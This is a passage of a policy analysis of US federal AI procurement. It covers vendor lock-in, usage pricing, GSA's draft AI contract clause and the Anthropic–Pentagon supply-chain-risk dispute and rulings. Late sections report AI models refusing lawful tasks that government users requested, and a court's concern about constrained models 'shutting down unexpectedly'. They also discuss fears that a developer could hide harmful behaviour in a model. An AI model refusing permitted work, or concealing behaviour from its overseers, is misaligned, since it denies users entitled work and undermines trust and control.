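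The FDA moved Elsa, which should have been technically much harder to move than the department's general chat service, yet the department presented the chat service as irreplaceable. The main difference was that the FDA was following a presidential order, and the department had no such order in October. The technical work of switching therefore seems manageable, at least for tools like these. The department's reluctance probably came more from habit, administrative effort and a preference for Claude than from technical difficulty. It may also have learned in March how disruptive switching is and decided not to do it again.

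In a price negotiation, an agency's willingness to leave a vendor matters as much as its ability to do so. Anthropic has less reason to offer the health department a good price if it expects the department to stay. The same could now be true of Google and the FDA. There is little public sign that the FDA returned Elsa to Claude after the court blocked the ban, so its staff may be getting used to Gemini.

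### Keeping a way out

The health department coped with losing Claude in March because it already had two alternatives. The nominal prices made alternatives easy to acquire, since an agency could take all four developers' offers for less than $3 a year. Charging by usage can also keep them cheap, because with no minimum order an agency pays almost nothing for a model it keeps in reserve.

The department's planned competition would make this arrangement permanent through a multiple-award blanket purchase agreement, in which an agency settles terms with several suppliers in advance and then orders from any of them. In June the department also asked companies for "transition strategies" for its future contracts, according to a notice reposted by FedOps. But a contract with several suppliers does not make staff use more than one. To leave a supplier quickly, an agency needs recent performance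 tests of a second model and people who know that model, and these cost money even if the model is free.

GSA's shared platform, USAi, offers models from several developers. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026) reports that agencies now pay "a platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", but that GSA did not give specifics about the price. Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, argues that the platform is worth paying for because GSA does "the boring work": it handles the purchasing and testing, and spares each agency a security approval process that can take months.

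Those are some of the slower steps in changing supplier, so USAi should make it easier to move between the models it carries. But it also makes agencies somewhat dependent on GSA. When Trump banned Anthropic, GSA removed the company from both USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) noted. An agency that relied on USAi for Claude would have lost access even if it had no replacement ready.

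Portability terms give a customer the right to take its data and other materials to a new supplier. The White House budget office recommended them in April 2025, before the one-dollar offers existed. In memorandum M-25-22, it told agencies to guard against lock-in through terms on data and model portability, the transfer of knowledge to government staff, and transparent prices. It also asked them to protect their continuing access to data when a contract ends.

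The memorandum has several limits:

- It applied to solicitations issued from about the end of September 2025, after GSA had announced the first offers from all four developers.
- It binds agencies and not suppliers, so an agency has to negotiate the terms it recommends. That is difficult for a single agency ordering a standard product for $1.
- "Model portability" means little for Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, because their developers do not let customers take the models away. It is more useful for open models or for software that an agency has paid someone to build.

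In March 2026, GSA proposed a standard contract clause to make portability more uniform. According to Lawfare, the draft covered the control and portability of data and overrode a supplier's own terms. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, agreed that weak exit rights and unchecked dependence on suppliers were real problems, but objected that GSA had combined its solutions with sourcing rules and political conditions in one overloaded clause. GSA issued the clause around the end of September as a deviation, which lets an agency depart from the purchasing regulations without a full rulemaking. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, reported that some of those who had commented on the draft were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

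Tillipman's main advice is that agencies should secure later prices and exit rights before staff depend on a product. She also wants them to track how dependent they are becoming. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote in March 2026. The first renewals went better than she predicted. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to large discounts, perhaps because GSA was negotiating for the whole government and two rivals still charged almost nothing. The renewals due around the end of 2028 will be a harder test of agencies' leverage, because by then they will have had three years to build workflows around these models.

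### Why usage bills are hard to predict

An agency deciding whether to leave a supplier needs to know what staying would cost. It can work out the cost of a licence by multiplying the fee by the number of staff, but with usage-based prices it has to estimate how many tokens the staff and the model will use. Several features of the technology make this difficult.

A model normally rereads the whole conversation each time the user sends a message. If each question and answer adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 1,000 tokens in the first round, 2,000 in the second and so on, for a total of 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* rounds. Ten rounds use 55,000 tokens and 20 rounds use 210,000, so doubling the length of a conversation nearly quadruples the cost of reading it. Discounts for rereading reduce the difference but do not remove it.

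Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers usually charge for that text, so two questions of the same length can cost very different amounts. The cost of using an AI agent is even harder to predict, because the agent decides how many files to open and how often to retry a failed step.

The number of users can also change quickly. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that weekly users of Claude for Government had increased about eightfold since February. If each person's use stayed the same, the bill would also grow about eightfold. Federal agencies start preparing their budgets about a year and a half before the money is available, so an estimate based on early use could be far too low.

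These uncertainties make suppliers harder to compare, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Suppose one model costs $2 per million tokens after its discount and needs 3 million for a task, while another costs $3 per million and needs 1 million. The task would cost $6 with the first model and $3 with the second. The size of a developer's discount therefore does not show which company would charge an agency less. The agency would have to run a sample of its own work through both models to find out.

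## Contract terms on what the models may do

An agency that tests two models on a sample of its work may find that one refuses some of the tasks, or that the developer's rules forbid them. A 50% discount is worth nothing for those tasks. The terms on permitted uses can matter more than price, because they determine whether the agency or the developer decides what staff may do with the model.

### Law, usage policy and contract

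The law sets the outer limit on a civilian agency's use of a model. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how agencies collect and share records about people, and an agency may act only within the powers Congress has given it. In memorandum M-25-21, the White House budget office also tells agencies to assess the impact of AI before they rely on it for decisions that could seriously affect people's rights or safety.

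A developer's usage policy often forbids more than the law does. Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, barred customers from building systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, although no general federal law bans such systems. The developer writes the policy alone and can change it.

The contract determines how far a developer's usage policy binds an agency. Agencies normally buy commercial software under the same licence as other customers, provided that it is consistent with federal law and meets their needs, and that licence usually includes the usage policy. The developer and the agency can also agree on exceptions. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that it would let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis but keep its bans on designing weapons and running disinformation campaigns.

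No contract can authorise an illegal act, so the law prevails over both the contract and the usage policy. If the usage policy conflicts with another part of the contract, an order-of-precedence clause determines which prevails by ranking the contract's documents. In GSA's commercial contracts, the schedule of supplies and services ranks first and the supplier's standard terms rank lower, according to *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government. A usage policy therefore binds an agency only where no higher-ranking term contradicts it.

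Even a binding policy is hard to enforce. GSA's standard commercial terms have long barred suppliers from cutting off an agency that they accuse of breaching a licence, so the supplier has to keep providing the service while it pursues a legal claim. Agencies can also have trouble enforcing a contract, because a model may refuse a request that the contract allows. Developers train some refusals into their models, and Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation*, point out that a contractor may be unable to make a model produce the output.

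### GSA's standard clause

In 2026 GSA tried to settle many of these questions with one standard clause for AI contracts. It circulated a version in January and a fuller draft in March, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). The March draft appeared a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* presented it as following the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The dispute may explain some of the wording, but GSA had begun work on the clause before Trump's order.

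Companies objected so strongly to the March draft that GSA postponed and rewrote it. GSA published the revised version in the Federal Register on 17 June as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). It asked for comments by 3 August, ahead of "future action (e.g., deviation and/or formal rulemaking)".

The March draft covered all AI systems that companies supplied or used under Schedule contracts. The June draft covered only large language models that process government data. It exempted models inside common commercial products, such as word processors, and models whose role is incidental to the purchase. But it extended the clause from Schedule contracts to all GSA contracts, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). A consultancy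 that uses a chatbot to draft a report for an agency might therefore have to comply, even though the agency didn't hire it to supply AI.

GSA took the quicker of these routes, the deviation, around the end of September. Some commenters were relieved by the result, which suggests that GSA had softened at least part of the June text. GSA's agreement with OpenAI, announced three weeks earlier, already incorporated what GSA called its "AI terms and conditions", but the announcement did not list them.

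### Permitted use

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies". GSA's clause would have overridden any conflicting supplier terms, so a supplier could not have held the government to a usage policy stricter than the law.

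The draft also said that the ban on refusals did not require a supplier to retrain its model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. A refusal can come from a person who enforces the policy, from a software filter around the model, or from the model's training. The March draft would probably have removed the first two kinds of refusal but not those that come from training. Ramsden and Loring doubt that a supplier could fully comply without retraining.

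They also explain the government's motive, which was to use what it pays for without being limited by a vendor's commercial or political worries. There is also a democratic argument for this, since voters can remove the officials who decide how to use a lawful power but have no say over a company's policy. However, Congress wrote many of the relevant laws before these models existed, so "lawful" includes uses it never considered. Some restrictions also reflect what the developer knows about its model's weaknesses. For instance, a developer may ban using its model to decide who gets a benefit because the model makes too many mistakes.

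The June draft narrowed the licence. Letson and colleagues quote its new wording, which makes the licence "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order. The licence covers only the commercially available functions needed for that work.

Lawyers disagree about whether the June draft kept the ban on refusals. Pullin and colleagues and the law firm Wiley, in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), write that GSA removed it. Letson and colleagues list it among the terms that stayed. Ramsden and Loring also treat it as current, but they place it in paragraph (b), which contains definitions in the June draft. The Coalition went through the June draft paragraph by paragraph and raised dozens of objections, none of them to a ban on refusals. Its members are unlikely to have overlooked one, so GSA probably removed it.

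Although the ban has been removed, the June draft's requirements still "take precedence over conflicting provisions in the Contractor's policies", and the clause is again in the highest-ranking part of the contract. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wanted this precedence to cover only the security, integrity and confidentiality of government data. Under the June wording, whether an order overrides the usage policy depends largely on how the agency describes the work. An order for a specific task that the policy forbids may override it, while an order for general office assistance does not conflict with any usage policy.

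### The agency's data

Under both drafts, the government owns what its staff put into a model and what the model produces, including logs and derived data. Suppliers may not use any of it for "training, fine-tuning, or otherwise improving" a model. Ramsden and Loring attribute this to a concern that companies might quietly improve their products at the government's expense. OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised business customers not to train on their data by default, so the ban restricts them less than it appears to. The June draft also forbids suppliers to sell the data or pass it to unauthorised companies.

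Ownership of outputs is more contentious. Under the June draft, if a consultancy loads its own handbook into a model and the model quotes it in an answer to an agency, the consultancy would keep the handbook in its original form, but the government would own the answer, whatever it draws on. The Coalition argues that this could transfer a company's existing property to the government without payment. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wants the government to own only its own data and to license custom work.

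The clause also limits who may see government data. The March draft let a supplier's staff read it when strictly necessary, if the supplier logged each occasion. The June draft requires technical controls that stop staff from seeing it during normal operations. These controls protect confidential records but make a usage policy harder to enforce. Automated filters can flag a suspicious request, but a person often has to read it to tell whether the customer is breaking the rules. The Coalition asked GSA whether the clause prohibits human review for "safety, abuse moderation, or quality assurance", and the Business Software Alliance asked for permission to use the data to prevent abuse.

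### "Unbiased AI principles"

Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" required agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It also directed the budget office to write guidance that took technical limitations into account. The guidance followed in December 2025. According to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it set transparency and documentation duties for suppliers and directed agencies to revise their purchasing policies. Agencies had to ask for at least a supplier's usage policy, a technical summary of the model, user guides and a way for staff to report bad answers.

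GSA's clause turned these principles into contract terms. A model "must be truthful" when a user asks for facts or analysis, must acknowledge uncertainty, and must be "a neutral, nonpartisan tool". The March draft gave "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma, and the June draft dropped the example. The June draft also lists ways suppliers must not deliberately introduce partisan judgments, such as through their choice of training data or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question).

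The June draft is stricter than the March version in one respect. It requires a supplier to ensure that the model follows the principles, rather than just make "commercial efforts" to follow them, although the order had told the budget office to allow for technical limits.

A supplier would show compliance in several steps:

1. On request, it gives the government existing documents on how it tests for bias and on the model's known biases and limitations.
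2. It regularly checks the system's answers against "verified factual sources".
3. It lets the government run automated tests of the model at any time. The government chooses the questions and need not reveal them, unless it relies on biased answers to take action against the supplier.
4. If the contracting officer finds a breach, the supplier receives written notice and a chance to fix the problem.
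5. If it fails to do so, the government can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the system.

The contracting officer limits that last charge to a percentage of the contract's value. With a 10% limit, for example, a supplier with a $2 million contract could be charged up to $200,000. The March draft set no limit and gave suppliers no chance to fix the problem, although the 2025 order had called for a "reasonable period to cure". The June draft added that chance but didn't say how many days suppliers would have, and the Coalition suggested 30 or 60.

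The Coalition's main objection is that no language model can always be truthful, because all of them sometimes invent facts. A supplier could therefore breach the clause without doing anything wrong. Neutrality has no agreed test. Two officials could disagree about whether the same answer on the minimum wage was partisan, and a new administration could judge it differently. Dropping the reference to diversity made the clause less openly political but left officials with more discretion.

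The Business Software Alliance wants the government to replace its secret tests with widely available ones. Secrecy prevents developers from training their models to answer the test questions well, but it also prevents suppliers from preparing for the standard. GSA could address both concerns by publishing its marking criteria and some sample questions while keeping the rest secret.

These principles may also bring back some of the pressure against refusals. Pullin and colleagues advise contractors to check how their models handle politically and socially sensitive questions, and to discuss built-in safety policies with the developers. An official could, for example, see a model's refusal to discuss immigration statistics as bias, even if the developer meant it as caution.

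### Disclosure and foreign components

The June draft would have contractors disclose every language model "used or made available" in performing a contract. The Coalition fears that a large company would have to list every AI tool its staff can open, including tools unrelated to the government's work. Suppliers would not have to hand over source code, model weights or trade secrets.

They would also have to report, within 30 days of winning a contract, whether they had configured a model to comply with foreign law. Read broadly, this could cover an American model whose developer had changed it to meet the European Union's AI Act. The Business Software Alliance wants the requirement to apply only to changes that a foreign government specifically requested and that differ materially from the standard product.

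A supplier must give 30 days' notice before replacing or materially changing a model, and must report within seven days of finding that a change has increased bias or weakened "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". The March draft had a similar duty alongside its ban on refusals. GSA apparently wanted developers' safeguards to keep working without blocking lawful requests, which is hard to achieve when the same filter that acts as a safeguard also blocks some lawful requests.

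The March draft prohibited "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". Almost every AI system contains open-source code by programmers from many countries, so hardly any product could have complied. The June draft instead requires contractors to "maximize" their use of models that American companies develop and operate, free of control by adversary governments. It permits "incidental" foreign parts that create no security risk.

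GSA asked commenters about changes to a model that could "covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions" while the supplier stayed the same. The worry is reasonable, because someone who controls a model's training can give it behaviour that ordinary tests miss. But the Business Software Alliance argues that suppliers often cannot trace where a model came from. Developers routinely adapt open models, train smaller models on the answers of larger ones, and keep incomplete records of both. The group concludes that the June draft would make many American products built on open models ineligible. That overstates the draft, which prefers American models but does not ban all others. Still, a product built on a Chinese model would struggle to qualify, because nobody could call its central component incidental.

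### Duties passed down to model makers

A government contract binds the company that signs it, which is often a reseller or consultancy rather than the developer. GSA's clause therefore contains "flowdown" terms, which require the contractor to pass certain duties on to other companies. The June draft distinguishes four roles. A developer trains the model or makes it available, an operator runs it on its computers, an integrator adapts it to a particular use, and a service provider delivers the finished product. In the original version of Elsa, the Food and Drug Administration's assistant, Anthropic was the developer, Amazon the operator and Deloitte the integrator.

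The contractor can write the duties into its agreements with these companies or obtain statements from them that they comply. The Coalition says neither works in practice, because the big developers will not negotiate their standard terms and do not write such statements for individual customers.

Open-weight models create a further difficulty because anyone can download the published weights and run the model without signing an agreement with the developer or even telling it. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, and that Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft were particularly concerned about open-weight and third-party models.

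Nvidia, which sells AI chips and publishes its own models, wrote that the clause would burden publishers who may never receive any government data. It called this "the opposite of the safeguarding outcome GSA intends, and contrary to the national interest". Nvidia said these publishers could not fulfil the duties, so the clause would shut their models out of government work. It also cited a July letter defending open-weight models, which it had signed with more than 230 other companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The letter argued that open models help customers avoid depending on one supplier.

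Palantir, which sells software platforms that run other companies' models, objected that the clause would make a platform responsible for models it does not control. It called this "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption". It asked GSA to withdraw the rule completely and argued that the agency had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule.

Nvidia does not want the publisher of an open model to be responsible for what happens in a government system, and Palantir does not want the platform to be. Each company has a fair point about its own position, but if GSA accepted both arguments in full, no supplier would answer for the model's behaviour and the agency would carry the risk. It would be sensible to make each party responsible for what it controls, such as protecting the data it hosts or answering for the system prompt it writes. An agency that chooses an open model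 may have to do its own testing of the model.

The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence and the more flexible approach to foreign components, but called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models and asked GSA to phase the clause in. The Coalition made the more practical suggestion that GSA could negotiate terms directly with the leading developers and publish a list of models that contractors may use. This would add little work because GSA already negotiates prices with these companies, but it would favour developers large enough to get GSA's attention.

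GSA asked commenters five questions, about the clause's scope, data ownership, supply-chain roles, flowdown and foreign control. None concerned the people whose benefits, taxes or visas an agency might use a model to assess, though they have at least as much at stake as the suppliers in whether a model may refuse a request.

### A lawful task that the usage policy forbids

Suppose a benefits agency wants a model to read call transcripts and flag callers who seem angry, so that a supervisor can call them back. The agency's lawyers confirm that this is legal, but the developer's usage policy, like Anthropic's in 2024, bans inferring people's emotions except for medical or safety reasons.

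| Terms of the contract | Does the usage policy still bind the agency? | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial licence, without GSA's clause | Yes | Ask the developer for an exception, or choose another model |
| March draft | No | Go ahead, and demand that the supplier remove any block based on its policy |
| June draft, order for "office assistance" | Probably | Ask for an exception, or amend the order to include the task |
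| June draft, order that names the task | Probably not | Go ahead, if the model will do it |

The last row is the least certain. The order makes call analysis part of the defined work, so the government's licence should cover it, and the clause outranks the developer's policy. But the developer could reply that its licence extends only to commercially available functions, and that it has never offered emotion detection to anyone. If the June draft kept the ban on refusals, as Letson and colleagues believe, the agency's case would be stronger. For an agency that orders under the clause GSA issued in September, the answer depends on how that clause words the licence and the order of precedence.

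The result also depends on whether the refusal comes from the model or the developer. If the developer has trained the model not to judge emotions, none of these contracts would require the developer to retrain it. If the model complies readily, the developer may never learn about the project, because its staff cannot normally read the transcripts. If the developer does find out, under GSA's standard terms it would have to file a claim and keep the service running.

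The agency can avoid most of this by naming the task in its request for quotes and testing each model on it before buying. The Schedule offers models from several developers, and one of them may allow the task.

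## Military contracts and the Anthropic dispute

GSA's March 2026 draft would have let civilian agencies use a model for any lawful purpose, even if the developer's usage policy prohibited it. The Pentagon had been demanding the same right from its own suppliers since the previous autumn. OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted versions of this any-lawful-use term. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The next day, Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products.

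### Work for the military

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. By January 2026 the usage policy for these customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The Pentagon's security agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects.

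Anthropic has very little control over Claude Gov once it is running. The company cannot see what the Pentagon asks the model, alter the model or switch it off. A monitoring tool scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot block anything. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they install it. The usage policy therefore binds the Pentagon only by contract, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

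Other developers also supply the armed forces. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial models, at first Google's Gemini and later others. By July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million users, according to the trade publication Nextgov/FCW. Some uses are much closer to combat. The US military confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and said people still made the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*).

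### Contract ceilings and money spent

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Actual spending may be far lower than these ceilings. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's agreement, it committed just under $2 million, about 1% of the ceiling. The four ceilings add up to $800 million, but there is no public total of what the companies have received.

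The 2025 agreements paid for prototypes. In 2026 the Pentagon moved on to putting models on its classified networks. On 1 May it announced agreements for "lawful operational use" with a group of companies that included OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, but not Anthropic. Little is publicly known about what it pays under these agreements.

### Anthropic's two exclusions

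The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing how to add Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but kept the two that had always been in its Pentagon contracts.

Anthropic objected to the use of Claude in lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person's decision, because it thought Claude was not reliable enough and a mistake could kill the wrong people. It objected to mass surveillance mainly because the law had not kept up. American agencies can buy some personal data, such as phone locations, from commercial brokers without a warrant. A model could use such data to assemble profiles of millions of people, while a human analyst could study only a few. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon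 that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans".

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put language permitting any lawful use into every contract for AI services. Meanwhile, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, were exchanging draft terms by email. Lin described these exchanges as consistently respectful, but in public the two sides were much less polite. Amodei published a long essay and gave an interview about the dangers of AI in surveillance and weapons, and Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

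Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

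Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. These were the two uses Anthropic had ruled out, so the dispute was mostly about who would decide which uses were allowed. Even limits on things the Pentagon did not plan to do could have caused it problems, because "mass surveillance" and "autonomous" have no agreed boundaries and officers would have had to guess how Anthropic interpreted them. But limits written into a contract might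 bind the next defence secretary, which a spokesman's statement does not.

### The ban and the designations

Trump posted the government-wide ban a little over an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the department.

Hegseth followed with his own post, directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and announcing that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the order barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to manage its own payroll. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban, but Hegseth never withdrew it.

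Agencies acted quickly. The State Department told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the National Nuclear Security Administration ordered the company to stop work.

On 3 March Hegseth made formal designations under two laws. Anthropic received notice the next day.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on military purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
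| Whose conduct creates the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What does it protect? | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Which court heard the challenge? | The federal district court in San Francisco | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
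| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

The main justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and complained that it wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said in a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. Such exceptions would have relaxed the limits, but a military would understandably object to telephoning a supplier in the middle of an operation.

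On 4 March, two days after the date on his memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. On 5 March the Pentagon ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon agreement.

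### The terms that OpenAI and others accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the ban. It said it had the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day his own company was banned, but OpenAI published parts of its contract, so readers can check his claim against those parts.

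The first version drew heavy criticism, and OpenAI announced stronger wording on surveillance a few days later. OpenAI has not published the whole contract.

| Subject | OpenAI's published terms, as amended in March 2026 | Do they add to existing law? |
|---|---|---|
| General use | The Pentagon may use the models for all lawful purposes | No |
| Autonomous weapons | The models will not independently direct them "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Very little |
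| Surveillance | The models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including with personal data bought from companies | Probably, for bought data |
| Intelligence agencies | The NSA and similar agencies need a further change to the contract | Yes, until the parties agree to that change |

The term on weapons mostly restates rules the Pentagon already has. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban such weapons, and the department can rewrite it. OpenAI argued that the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when it was signed. The published wording partly supports this, because its passage on testing cites the 2023 version of the directive. But "Department policy" has no date, so the Pentagon could argue that it means the policy in force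 at any given time.

The term on surveillance is stronger. Buying Americans' location data may be legal, so a promise not to track them with it goes beyond what the law clearly requires. However, the term is worded as consistent with applicable laws, and it covers only intentional surveillance. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that a lawful programme with a foreign target does not breach it, even if the programme also collects a great deal of data on Americans.

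OpenAI relied less on wording than on how it would supply the models. It said it would run them only in the cloud, with its own safety filters and with security-cleared staff involved. This arrangement gives OpenAI more practical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. It is also hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum, since a company that operates its own filters is better placed to interfere with a mission than one that cannot access its model. OpenAI's freedom to use those filters may since have narrowed. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model the military depends on unless the government approves (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

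In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google's classified agreement allows any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly also states that the models should not be used for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operations. If that report is accurate, these limits are closer to a statement of intent than to a ban. Axios reported that xAI agreed in February 2026 to allow any lawful use of its models in classified work, and there is little public sign that it asked for limits of its own.

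### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the designation under section 3252. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and made the block permanent.

Her main finding was that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The First Amendment protects a company that criticises the government on a matter of public concern, even during a contract negotiation. The government can still win if it shows it would have done the same without the speech. Its lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly.

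Lin rejected this for several reasons. Anthropic had kept both restrictions for two years, while the Pentagon gave it security clearances and praised its work. She found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record from before the dispute became public. The posts attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology, and Michael, in his memorandum, blamed the company's statements to the press for raising the level of risk.

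The timing is weaker evidence than Lin suggested. Anthropic refused the term and criticised the Pentagon on the same day, so a punishment the next day could have been for either. Two days before Amodei's public statement, Hegseth had also threatened the designation as the penalty for refusing the term. The officials' own words and the breadth of the measures are much better evidence. If the Pentagon had been worried only about its own systems, it would have had no reason to stop the housing finance regulator from using Claude, or to tell suppliers whom they could deal with in their private business.

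Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. Anthropic could then have explained that the main fear in the memorandum was mistaken, because it could not disable or alter a model already running on Pentagon systems. By the summer the government no longer claimed that it could. Government lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might hide harmful behaviour in a future model. Lin replied that many suppliers could do this, and that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it.

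She held that section 3252 covers covert acts such as sabotage, not a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He told Congress that no milder measures were available but did not discuss any, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, when it should have come from the under secretary for intelligence.

Finally, she found signs that the stated reasons were a pretext, including Michael's email of 4 March and officials' discussions about using Anthropic's new Mythos model in sensitive work. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) cited reports that the NSA, part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos while the designation was in force.

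Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points. She rejected its claim that Trump's order breached the separation of powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none. She also said the Pentagon could stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic challenged the other designation in the D.C. Circuit, which hears such cases under the 2018 Act. In April the court declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

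At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao focused on how unpredictable AI models are. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach".

The three judges divided the same way on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Katsas wrote for himself and Rao, and Henderson dissented. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude, by the department or its contractors, created a risk that the Act covers.

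The appeals court relied partly on Claude's past behaviour. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into its models had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic and the Pentagon had also argued over whether their contract barred Claude's use in a military operation overseas. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

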